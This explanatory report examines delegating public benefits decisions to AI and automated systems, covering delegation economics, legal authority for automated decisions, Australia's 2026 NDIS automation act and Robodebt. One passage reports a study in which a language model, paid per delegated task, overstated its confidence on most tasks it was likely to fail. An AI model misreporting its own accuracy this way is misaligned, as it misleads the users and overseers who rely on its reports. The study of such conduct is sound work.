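It can also fail when the agent has to work to become informed. Suppose an official must spend days chasing hospital records to learn the right length, but may simply award twelve months if the records never arrive. The official then has little reason to chase them. The minister could forbid awards of about twelve months, so that an uninformed official has only unattractive options. But if the official is unbiased, twelve months is also the minister's own best guess, so forbidding it leads to a worse award whenever the search fails. If the official is slightly biased, the forbidden award is no longer the minister's best guess, so forbidding it does less harm. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, prove that when the effort of searching falls within a certain range, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

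Jo objects to the ally principle because an agency is not a single agent. In her model, a subordinate makes a decision and a boss can overrule it with some effort. Suppose the minister's ideal policy is 0 on a scale, the career officials' is −3, and overruling is worth the effort only if a decision is more than 2 away from what the boss wants. If the minister appoints a boss who also favours 0, the officials choose −2 and the boss lets it stand. If the boss favours +2, the officials choose 0, the minister's ideal. Jo and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, conclude that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the ally principle. Empirical tests have given mixed results. Most of them examine whether legislatures delegate more when the same party controls the executive.

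The *uncertainty principle* holds that delegation is worth more when the principal knows less, because the value of delegating, s² − b² − t², rises with s². Laussel and Long (2019) distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the agent's bias, which is a reason to allow less discretion. A bias of exactly three months reduces the value of delegating by 9, but a bias that is equally likely to be zero or six months reduces it on average by (0 + 36)/2 = 18, although the average bias is the same. An office should therefore be more cautious with a system whose bias it has not measured, even if it has no reason to think the bias is worse than average.

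The uncertainty principle fails when whatever makes the minister more uncertain also makes the agent less accurate. Imagine a new illness that lasts a few weeks in some people and years in others. The variance of the right award rises from 48 to 60. But a system trained on old claims has no data on the illness, so the variance of its random error rises from 9 to 45. With a bias of three months, the value of delegating to it falls from 30 to 6, even though the minister is more uncertain than before. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) criticize this literature more broadly. They show that surprisingly many of its results depend on assuming that uncertainty is the same whichever policy one chooses.

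### When the system's aims are not quite the principal's

The spatial model has a single decision and a known bias, but someone who delegates to an AI system often knows neither which decisions will come up nor exactly what the system is disposed to pursue. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models this situation with three variables. *Accuracy* is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth. *Alignment* is how closely its objectives match the principal's, for example in how it weighs a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment. *Reach* is the range of problems it can act on and actions it can take.

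If a principal and an agent share the same values, the principal should be willing to delegate any decision to the agent exactly when the principal has *total trust* in it, a condition Kevin Dorst and colleagues identified in 2021. Total trust means that, for every quantity and every k, if the principal learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least k, the principal will expect that too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Whenever the principal would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must have the same preference. This is so demanding because any disagreement will matter in at least one decision when there is no limit on the decisions that may come up.

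Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. In one example, a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain before every wet day and 40 per cent before every dry one. If you have no idea whether it will rain tomorrow and are about to be offered a bet on it at odds you don't yet know, you are better off letting the forecaster decide, because at middling odds it will always choose correctly and at extreme odds it will do what you would have done anyway. Yet the forecaster is badly underconfident. Before a wet day, it would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, whereas you would accept if you knew its record and saw its forecast.

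Herrmann and colleagues propose a score for limited delegation that treats each decision as a gamble to accept or reject, which fairly describes granting or refusing a claim. The loss L adds up the size of every mistake, whether accepting a bad gamble or rejecting a good one, weighted by how likely the principal thinks it is. If the principal and agent would face the same problems, the principal should delegate when the agent's L is no higher than its own. If the agent would face different problems, the gains from correct decisions (G) also matter, and the principal should choose whichever of the two has the lower L − G.

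Delegating to a better-informed agent can still be worse than deciding yourself. Suppose a box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice knows nothing more, so she always opens it and makes 2 on average. Bob knows one value that the box does not contain, but he acts as if every payoff were either 4 higher or 3 lower than it is. If Alice leaves the choice to Bob, she makes about 1.92 on average, so she should keep it. In another example, Bob reasons exactly as Alice does but can also open two boxes that she cannot, each with a guaranteed positive payoff. Here she should delegate, even if Bob charges a modest fee.

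Estimating a system's reach requires particular care in government. A benefits system may be able to search every bank record each night and reopen awards that officials settled years ago. The office would then be delegating decisions that nobody used to make, and a comparison based on last year's claims would not include them.

The model has limits, most of which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and maximise expected utility, which people rarely do and neural networks may not do. The score covers only choices between accepting and rejecting. A principal could find out which agent does better by trying them, but this becomes less acceptable as the stakes rise. The model also has one principal with one set of values, so it cannot show how a divided public should weigh one kind of mistake against another.

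The principal must also find out how accurate the agent is, and cannot safely rely on its own report. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game, because users who believed the agent was honest would blame its failures on bad luck, and it could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. They also gave this role to a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it was likely to fail. They calculate that this behaviour eliminates 68 per cent of the gains from delegation, and that even a user who fully understood the agent's strategy could recover less than a third of the loss. An office that pays a supplier for each claim its system handles creates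 a similar incentive, which is one reason to measure error rates independently.

### An office with 100,000 claims

Suppose the benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, and the amount it pays depends on a claimant's other income. Officials get 8 per cent of the claims wrong, and the office is considering a system that gets 5 per cent wrong. Deciding a claim fully by hand takes 60 minutes, so with a staff year of 1,650 hours, the office needs the equivalent of about 61 full-time staff to decide them all. On these figures, the system looks clearly worth adopting, because it would cut mistakes from 8,000 a year to 5,000 and free most of those staff for other work.

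But 3,000 of the system's 5,000 mistakes fall on 10,000 people with irregular incomes, such as agency workers and seasonal staff. The system gets 30 per cent of their claims wrong, against 2.2 per cent for the other 90,000 claimants, so the average of 5 per cent describes neither group. If officials get 8 per cent wrong in both groups, the office can make far fewer mistakes by giving officials the claims from people with irregular incomes and leaving the rest to the system.

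| Who decides | Mistakes, irregular incomes | Mistakes, other claimants | Total | Officials' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 | 100,000 hours |
| The system decides everything | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | None |
| Officials decide irregular incomes, the system the rest | 800 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 10,000 hours |

The divided arrangement requires 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time staff. The office could instead use those hours to check every claim for 6 minutes. To do equally well, these checks would have to correct 2,200 of the system's 5,000 mistakes without introducing new ones. Whether they would depends on how much reviewers improve the system's decisions.

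Officials may find irregular incomes difficult too, but dividing the claims still reduces mistakes as long as officials get fewer than 30 per cent of the irregular ones wrong. The office must also recognise the irregular claims before anybody decides them, and it will miss some people whose earnings look steady in the records but are not.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) states the general rule that a person should delegate a category of cases if and only if the machine's expected loss in that category is lower than their own. The paper also shows that a human-machine team can perform far worse if the machine is designed without regard to which cases people will delegate. If officials in the benefits office are going to decide claims with irregular incomes anyway, there is little point in paying the supplier to improve the system on those claims, and the money would do more good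 if spent on the other 90,000.

An average error rate also depends on the mix of claimants, which can change even if the system doesn't. If more people take agency work and the share of claimants with irregular incomes grows from 10 per cent to 30, the system's overall error rate will rise from 5 per cent to 10.6. It becomes less accurate than the officials once that share passes about 21 per cent. A manager who remembers only that the system was more accurate than the officials in its first year will have no reason to compare them again.

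A count of mistakes also does not show how large they are. If the system's mistakes about irregular incomes tend to be large, it could make fewer mistakes than the officials and still do more harm.

### Shared mistakes and scattered ones

Officials' mistakes also differ from the system's in how likely a second decision is to correct them, which error rates don't show. One official misreads a payslip, another forgets an allowance, and a third is tired. If these mistakes are independent, a claimant with an irregular income can ask a second official to decide afresh, and the chance that both get it wrong is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent, which is 64 people out of 10,000. But if the system goes wrong because it treats one good month's earnings as typical of the year, running it again will give the same answer, and all 3,000 mistakes will remain.

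Officials share training and guidance and find the same files hard, so they are not really independent. Two officials would therefore both decide wrongly about somewhere between 64 and 800 people, which is well below 3,000 even at the upper end.

If each official's mistakes were unrelated to everyone else's, the yearly total would also be predictable, falling between about 7,830 and 8,170 in 95 years out of 100. But a faulty update to a single automated system could add thousands of mistakes overnight.

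Shared mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones while they go unnoticed, but they are easier to correct once somebody finds them. If the office changes how the system treats monthly earnings, most of the 3,000 mistakes may disappear, whereas no single instruction would correct the various slips of 61 people.

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) reports that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that decision-makers are sometimes better off using several different, less precise algorithms than sharing one more precise algorithm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined people who applied for jobs with employers that used models from one supplier, pymetrics. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten, even though the positions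 used different models. An applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics have overstated the problem. They doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will lose out everywhere, and find that the remaining objections have some force but are not decisive. Raghavan knows the original argument, having co-written the 2021 paper. The hiring figures show that rejections can cluster, but clustering alone does not prove that a shared algorithm treats people worse than the employers' own judgement would.

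Unlike a job applicant, a benefits claimant has nowhere else to apply. That was true before the office used any software, and its officials already followed one set of rules. But individual officials could still decide differently, which gave a claimant some chance of a different answer the second time. An automated system may remove that variety, and buying a second system may not restore it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues suggesting that separate systems tend to exclude the same people when they share components or training data. A fresh decision by an official is more likely to be independent than a second system's, provided the official works from the original payslips and has not seen the first system's figure.

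## Giving legal authority for an automated decision

An office that has found a system more accurate than its officials still needs legal authority to use it. An official can refuse the warehouse worker's claim because parliament gave the power to a minister and the law treats the official as acting for that minister. If a program refuses the claim, a tribunal may ask whether anyone with the power to refuse it has done so. Courts worked out most of the relevant rules for people and companies long before they had to apply them to software.

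### What a legislature may give away

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may not hand that power to anyone else, but it may let an agency fill in the details of a statute if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* in 1928, and only in 1935 has it struck down statutes for failing the test.

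*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, shows how little the test requires. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set neither a rate nor a cap, and required only that the funding be "sufficient" for purposes it described. Consumers' Research, a campaign group, argued that Congress had given away the power to tax. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Under Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The word "sufficient" met that standard because it bars the FCC from raising either less or more than the programmes need. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, wanted Congress to set at least a rate or a cap.

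The act that covers the warehouse worker's claim would easily pass this test. Automation does not change this, because the test concerns the instructions Congress gave, not the equipment the agency uses to follow them. A statute might still fail if it required the office to pay the claimants a model ranked highest but did not state the ranking's purpose.

The limits differ in other countries. The British Parliament may give a power to almost anyone it likes. Under Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law, a statute that authorises ministers to make regulations must specify the content, purpose and extent of that authority.

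### Passing the power on

Under a separate rule, whoever receives the power may not delegate it to someone else (*delegatus non potest delegare*). Applied strictly, this rule would require the minister to read every disability claim personally.

British law avoids this result through the *Carltona principle*. In 1943 a food company, Carltona, objected that an official had requisitioned its factory without the people who legally held the power ever considering the matter. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, replied that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally. In law, an official's decision is the minister's own, so the minister has not delegated it. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and would also answer for entrusting an important matter to someone too junior.

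The principle is only a presumption about what Parliament meant. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed two convictions of the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The Court read the legislation as requiring the secretary of state to consider the detention order personally, but a junior minister had made it.

The Carltona principle may not allow a computer program to decide benefits claims for a minister as an official does. Lord Greene's point about workload applies well enough to an office with 100,000 claims, and a minister can defend the choice of a program to parliament much as they would defend the choice of an official. But the principle only lets someone else's consideration of a case count as the minister's, and if a program refuses a claim by itself, nobody has considered it. Legislating is safer. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security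 Act 1998 allows a computer to make the secretary of state's decisions on benefits, provided that an official is responsible for operating it.

American courts presume that the head of an agency may delegate to subordinates but not to outsiders. In *US Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not leave certain decisions about telephone competition to state regulators without permission from Congress. The judges worried that delegating outside an agency makes it less clear who is accountable. On that reasoning, it matters a good deal whether the benefits program belongs to the office or to a supplier.

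### Power in private hands

The *private nondelegation doctrine* restricts the transfer of government power to private parties. Its main source is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners' representatives, set wages and hours that bound their competitors. The Court objected that the law gave self-interested parties power over their rivals. Four years later the Court accepted a revised scheme in which the coal industry proposed prices and a public commission approved or changed them.

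The FCC case raised this question too. A private non-profit company estimates each quarter how much the telephone subsidy fund needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set what telephone companies pay. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures count as approved. A lower court had thought the FCC was merely rubber-stamping them. The Supreme Court held that the company was only an adviser, because the FCC could revise its figures and remained in control. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine existed as a separate rule.

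A benefits office could satisfy this standard by keeping a right to reject the supplier's settings, even if it never used that right. The doctrine therefore offers little protection against a supplier whose judgement nobody in the office can assess. An office may still breach it by giving up the right, for example by signing a contract that lets the supplier retrain the model or move the cut-off for refusals without approval. In Britain, the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers authorise contractors to perform many ministerial functions, and generally treats the contractor's acts as the minister's own.

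### Measuring instrument or substitute expert

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American law already allows agencies to rely on machine learning. They see an algorithm as a more complicated version of the measuring instruments agencies have always used, and an inspector who reads a thermometer does not delegate power to it. Because an algorithm has no interests of its own, they argue, it does not raise the concern in *Carter Coal* about self-interested delegates. It also needs a mathematically stated objective before it can run, so officials must define what they want at least as precisely as the intelligible principle standard requires. People still choose the objective and the data, and decide whether to use the result.

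The comparison works for recorded facts, such as the date of the worker's last payslip. It is weaker for forecasts, which already contain their designers' value judgements, and it fails for judgements about what is "reasonable". The point about objectives also does not fully apply to the AI agents that offices can now buy, because developers train a language model on general objectives and an office then instructs it in ordinary words. An instruction such as "Decide whether this person can reasonably be expected to work" is no more precise than the act.

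In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron point out that legislators and judges tolerate broad delegation to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to circumstances. They argue that an agency that buys a system its own staff cannot explain or adjust has given up the qualities that justified trusting it with power. Their examples include an Arkansas program that cut the hours of home care for disabled people. They do not want agencies to abandon automation, but would judge a system by whether it adds to what an agency can do.

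Coglianese and Lehr seem to have the stronger argument on strictly legal grounds, since American courts do not require an agency to remain expert to keep its powers. Calo and Citron give a legislature better guidance on whether to grant such a power. Their argument is weak against a program that adds up payslips, because no agency was created to do that job, but much stronger against one that replaces the judgement of medical assessors, whom the office may then stop employing.

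### When an output is not a decision

Even when an office has the authority to automate a decision, its system's output may not legally count as one. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, saying it had sent the letter by mistake. An official had typed some details into a template, and software had produced the letter, which the official did not read before it went out.

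In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two judges to one that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only an outward expression. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt as technology changes how governments make decisions.

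The majority was dealing with an official who had not decided to waive anything, so the case need not mean that every automated outcome is void. Taken literally, though, its test would exclude any output that no person had thought about. If the program granted the warehouse worker her payment, the office might later disown the award. If the program refused her, she might have no decision to appeal against.

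Legislatures can remove the difficulty by treating a system's output as somebody's decision. Australia has done this piecemeal. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) counts 46 "computer delegation" provisions in Australian statutes as of 2024, many without safeguards.

### Germany's line at discretion

Germany has a general rule instead. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves no discretion or *margin of assessment*. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law separately restricts solely automated decisions.

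The limit that section 35a sets on automation differs slightly from the distinction between recorded facts and evaluative judgements. German courts usually decide for themselves what an open term in a statute means, and allow authorities a margin of assessment only in limited fields, such as marking examinations or appraising civil servants. Applying a term such as "reasonable" may therefore take considerable judgement without involving such a margin, in which case section 35a does not forbid automating the decision.

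It would not govern a German benefits office in any case. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits full automation of social security decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automatic process would have missed. If the warehouse worker attaches a letter from her hospital, the office must consider the relevant facts in it even if the form had no field for them.

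### Australia automates a "state of mind"

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for care, equipment and other support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants at the end of March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced the bill on 14 May, mainly to slow the growth of spending and combat fraud. One part allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to use computer programs for administrative actions, including those that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

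Some of this breadth comes from the way Australian statutes describe ordinary checks. The agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived on time and in the approved form. Being satisfied is a state of mind, even when it only requires comparing two dates. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which sets out the government's case, reports that the agency already relies heavily on computers to process over 660,000 claims a day and could not do so by hand. The government wanted express legal authority for this use of computers.

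For any evaluative decision, the chief executive must first make a *standard operating procedure instrument*, which works like a decision tree. It lists circumstances that a program can establish objectively and sets the outcome that must always follow from them. A person decides any case that does not fit the listed circumstances. In the memorandum's example, a program could approve a claim for inexpensive equipment if the price is below a set limit, the item is on an approved list, and the purchase is consistent with the participant's plan.

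Under this procedure, the chief executive makes the judgement once, for a whole class of cases, and the program only looks up facts. This is a reasonable way to automate simple approvals, but it overrides an old principle of administrative law, that anyone with a discretion must stay willing to depart from their own policy in an unusual case. An unusual claim will reach a person only if whoever drafted the instrument foresaw what might make it unusual.

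The act lists only a few provisions for automation, mainly those on claims and payments and on sorting supports into groups. The minister can add others by an instrument that parliament may disallow. If a provision involves evaluation, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The government explained that it had left out provisions where it did not yet know how automation would work, and named the age and residency requirements as ones it might add later.

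The law treats whatever a program does as done by the chief executive, which resolves the *Pintarich* problem. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what a person could lawfully have done. The chief executive may also replace an incorrect result, and must report the kinds of errors and replacements each year. Any notice that the law already requires must disclose that a program took the action.

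### What the critics objected to

Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney sent the Senate the most detailed criticism of the automation clauses. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automated systems to make discretionary decisions. They warned that the minister can add any provision of the act, so the power could in theory be used to automate the whole scheme. They proposed that programs should generally not exercise discretion or judgement unless this clearly benefits the person concerned.

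They also objected that parliament cannot disallow a standard operating procedure instrument. This seems a serious flaw in the design.

 Parliament can veto the choice of which provisions to automate, but not the rules that decide people's claims under them.

The act leaves existing rights of appeal formally intact, but outside the appeal process only the chief executive can replace a program's result, and cannot delegate that power to staff. Brennan and colleagues predicted a bottleneck, with participants making requests that nobody is obliged to consider. They also feared that the clauses would obstruct internal review, since the scheme's rules stop decision-makers from reviewing their own decisions and the law attributes every automated decision to the chief executive. According to the government's memorandum to the Parliament of Australia, a specific clause resolves this by allowing the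 chief executive to review such decisions personally. The memorandum also confirms that automation does not create a right of appeal on the merits where a person had none before.

Separate rules for a new way of planning support pose a larger threat to appeals. Brennan and colleagues understood from the government's consultation papers that a needs assessment would count as an input to the plan, not as a decision in its own right. A tribunal could then order a new assessment but could not correct the plan itself. Participants have good reason to care about this, because new tribunal cases against the agency rose by 77 per cent in 2024–25 and the original decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that a program would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative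 organisations call for transparency on 'Computer-Generated NDIS Plans'* warned that participants would find it hard to correct errors and had no clear guarantee that anyone would consider their written evidence.

The act also keeps a result valid when the agency neglects the safeguards, whether by failing to take reasonable steps or by failing to disclose that a program acted. The government argued that doubts about validity could disrupt thousands of payments a day. That is a good reason to protect payments already made, but the clause protects refusals too. A participant can still ask a court to overturn a refusal on other grounds, but not merely because nobody tested the program.

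### From bill to law

On 1 July the House of Representatives agreed to two changes that bear on automation. One requires the chief executive to publish a proposed standard operating procedure instrument at least seven days before making it. This gives interested groups time to read the instrument but little time to test it, and the rule does not cover automation that involves no evaluation. The other adds an independent review of the whole act. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) dates the review to 2029, but the later memorandum ties it to another review that must begin in October 2027. The reviewers must consider appeal rights but are not required to consider automation.

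Accounts of the Senate's amendments differ. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no amendments on automation. *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, by Plan Partners, a company that manages participants' funding, lists an added right to have a person review automated decisions. The wording of the act would show whether it includes that right.

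Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force. The automation clauses took effect a week after the signing. According to the scheme's website on 1 December, automated claims and payment processing were among the changes already in effect, and people would continue to make complex or discretionary decisions, such as those on plans (NDIS, 2026). This is current practice, but the act does not require it, since the minister could add the planning provisions later. The new way of planning begins in April 2027, and even if a person signs every plan after that, a program may already have set the budget.

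### A general law, still unwritten

Brennan and colleagues want any such clause to identify the decisions it covers, the officers legally responsible, and the safeguards. Australia has no general statute that requires this. The royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. A public consultation closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the task to the Attorney-General, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.

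Progress since then has been slow. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency's dispatch from Australia, reported in early November that the Attorney-General's Department was still preparing the framework and had announced no date for a draft. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, had introduced her own bill in September. It would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision and explain the basis for it, and would give people a right to request review. The House was still considering the bill in November.

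Agencies are designing their legal frameworks one at a time, and not always well. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on an algorithm that sets older people's level of home care and that assessors cannot override. The Ombudsman found that the health department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

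### A minister who cannot be questioned

All these arrangements attribute the program's work to a person or a public authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appeared to do the opposite when he presented a program called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption.

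The legal position was more conventional than the announcement, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. On paper, the prime minister therefore answers to parliament for whatever it does. The opposition objected that the constitution allows only people to be ministers, and announced a challenge in the Constitutional Court. When the government played a video of Diella addressing parliament that September, opposition members protested loudly. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the speech provided some information at most. Members could not usefully cross-examine a recording, and dismissing Diella would not punish it.

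Calling the program a minister therefore adds nothing to accountability and may obscure who is accountable. If Diella wrongly excludes a bidder, parliament needs to question Rama, the officials who set the criteria, and AKSHI, the state agency that built the system. In December 2025 a court placed the head of AKSHI under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of the agency's own tenders. In October 2025 Rama had announced plans for 83 further assistants, one for each member of parliament from the governing Socialist Party, which would follow debates and advise the members on how to respond. Members who are supposed to scrutinise the government would then depend on advice from a system it supplies.

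## Turning the law into instructions for a system

An office with clear legal authority to automate still has to turn the act's wording into instructions that software can follow. Legislators write for officials, who can ask a colleague what a phrase means or notice when it produces an absurd result. A programmer has to settle such questions before the first claim arrives, and in doing so may make policy that legislators never voted on.

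A minor rule in the regulations allows the benefits office to accept a late medical report if the claimant had a good reason for the delay. The warehouse worker's report arrives nine days late because her specialist was on leave.

### Three ways to write down "a good reason"

If the office uses fixed rules, a programmer has to list the reasons that count. Suppose the online form offers a stay in hospital, a death in the family and a postal failure. The worker ticks "other" because her specialist was on holiday, and the program rejects her report. The programmer hadn't thought of that reason, so nobody had decided whether it should count.

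A supplier can train a model without a list, using several thousand past cases in which officials accepted or rejected late reports. The model reproduces the pattern in those decisions, so if the officials tended to believe people who wrote fluent letters, it will favour fluent letters. The policy then comes from old habits and from somebody's choice of which years to include, and nobody has written it down.

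A language model can take the regulation in ordinary words. The office might add an instruction such as "Be fair but firm", and the model will probably handle a case involving a specialist's holiday well. But firmness is not in the regulation, so whoever typed the word changed the policy, and how much it changed depends on how the developer trained the model. After the supplier installs a new version, the office may start rejecting letters it would have accepted the week before, even though nobody there changed the instructions.

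Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a legal test for this last problem. American law would specify when updating a model counts as amending the rule it applies, and an agency making such an update would have to follow a fresh procedure. Agencies would also keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Caputo reports that US federal agencies have declared more than 3,600 uses of AI and class 445 of them as "high-impact".

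Fixed rules work worst in cases that nobody foresaw, but anyone who can read the code can find the mistake. A language model handles unforeseen cases better, but its mistakes can't be found by reading its code.

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) is the first full statement of the problem, and it draws largely on systems with fixed rules. Colorado launched such a system in September 2004 to decide claims for health cover, food stamps and other benefits. State programmers wrote the policy into tables, and a private company, EDS, built the software that applied them. By April 2007 the programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. Under one, the system refused health cover to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that had no basis in law. Under another, it gave food stamps to college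 students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to get around its errors.

Programmers rarely know the policy they are encoding, and they prefer yes-or-no questions. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. The design of a form can also leave out part of the law. In 2005 Florida accepted benefit applications only through a website whose menu had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, so nobody could make such a claim even though state law allowed it.

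American agencies must usually take public comments on a draft of a general rule, and must give notice and a hearing when they decide about one person. Citron argues that neither protection catches a mistake in the code. The mistake applies to everybody, as a general rule does, but the public never sees a draft. Claimants at a hearing see only the decision in their own case, and can't easily tell whether the agency got the facts wrong or applied a rule that does not exist in law.

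Officials made their own rules long before computers. Citron cites research by Evelyn Brodkin on front-line staff who invent working rules when the official ones are unclear or contradictory. If one official's rule is wrong, a system that automates it applies the mistake to every claimant.

Automation may also shape the law itself. According to Citron, technical specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

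### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, began with its designers choosing a rule that the law did not allow, not with a programming error. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the designers used annual figures from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so.

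Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and nothing in the other 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work, and correctly reports that she has no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200.

| For each fortnight on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
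|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit on that income | A$600 | 600 − 0.5 × 800 = A$200 |
| Benefit she received | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$5,200. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it in 13 of them would have the same annual total and would owe that amount. The department could not tell the two cases apart from the tax record. Its data-matching procedure resolved the doubt by placing the burden of proof on the recipient, who sometimes had to produce evidence of earnings from as far back as 2010–11.

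Averaging would have worked for people who earned the same amount all year. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody on these payments who had income did so, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year.

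### How officials handled the warnings

A royal commission found in July 2023 that the Department of Social Services had advised, before the scheme began, that averaging was unlawful. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, so ministers approved the policy without learning that averaging was its central rule.

By the end of 2016 critics were publicly calling the debts inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they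 prepared the cabinet proposal. The Commission classed both officials' conduct as serious corruption and cleared four other people.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals struck down debts calculated by averaging many times, but the scheme continued. A ruling for one claimant cancels one debt but leaves the system's instruction in place, unless someone is responsible for reporting the ruling to the people who maintain the system. The government stopped only after the Solicitor-General, its second most senior lawyer, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

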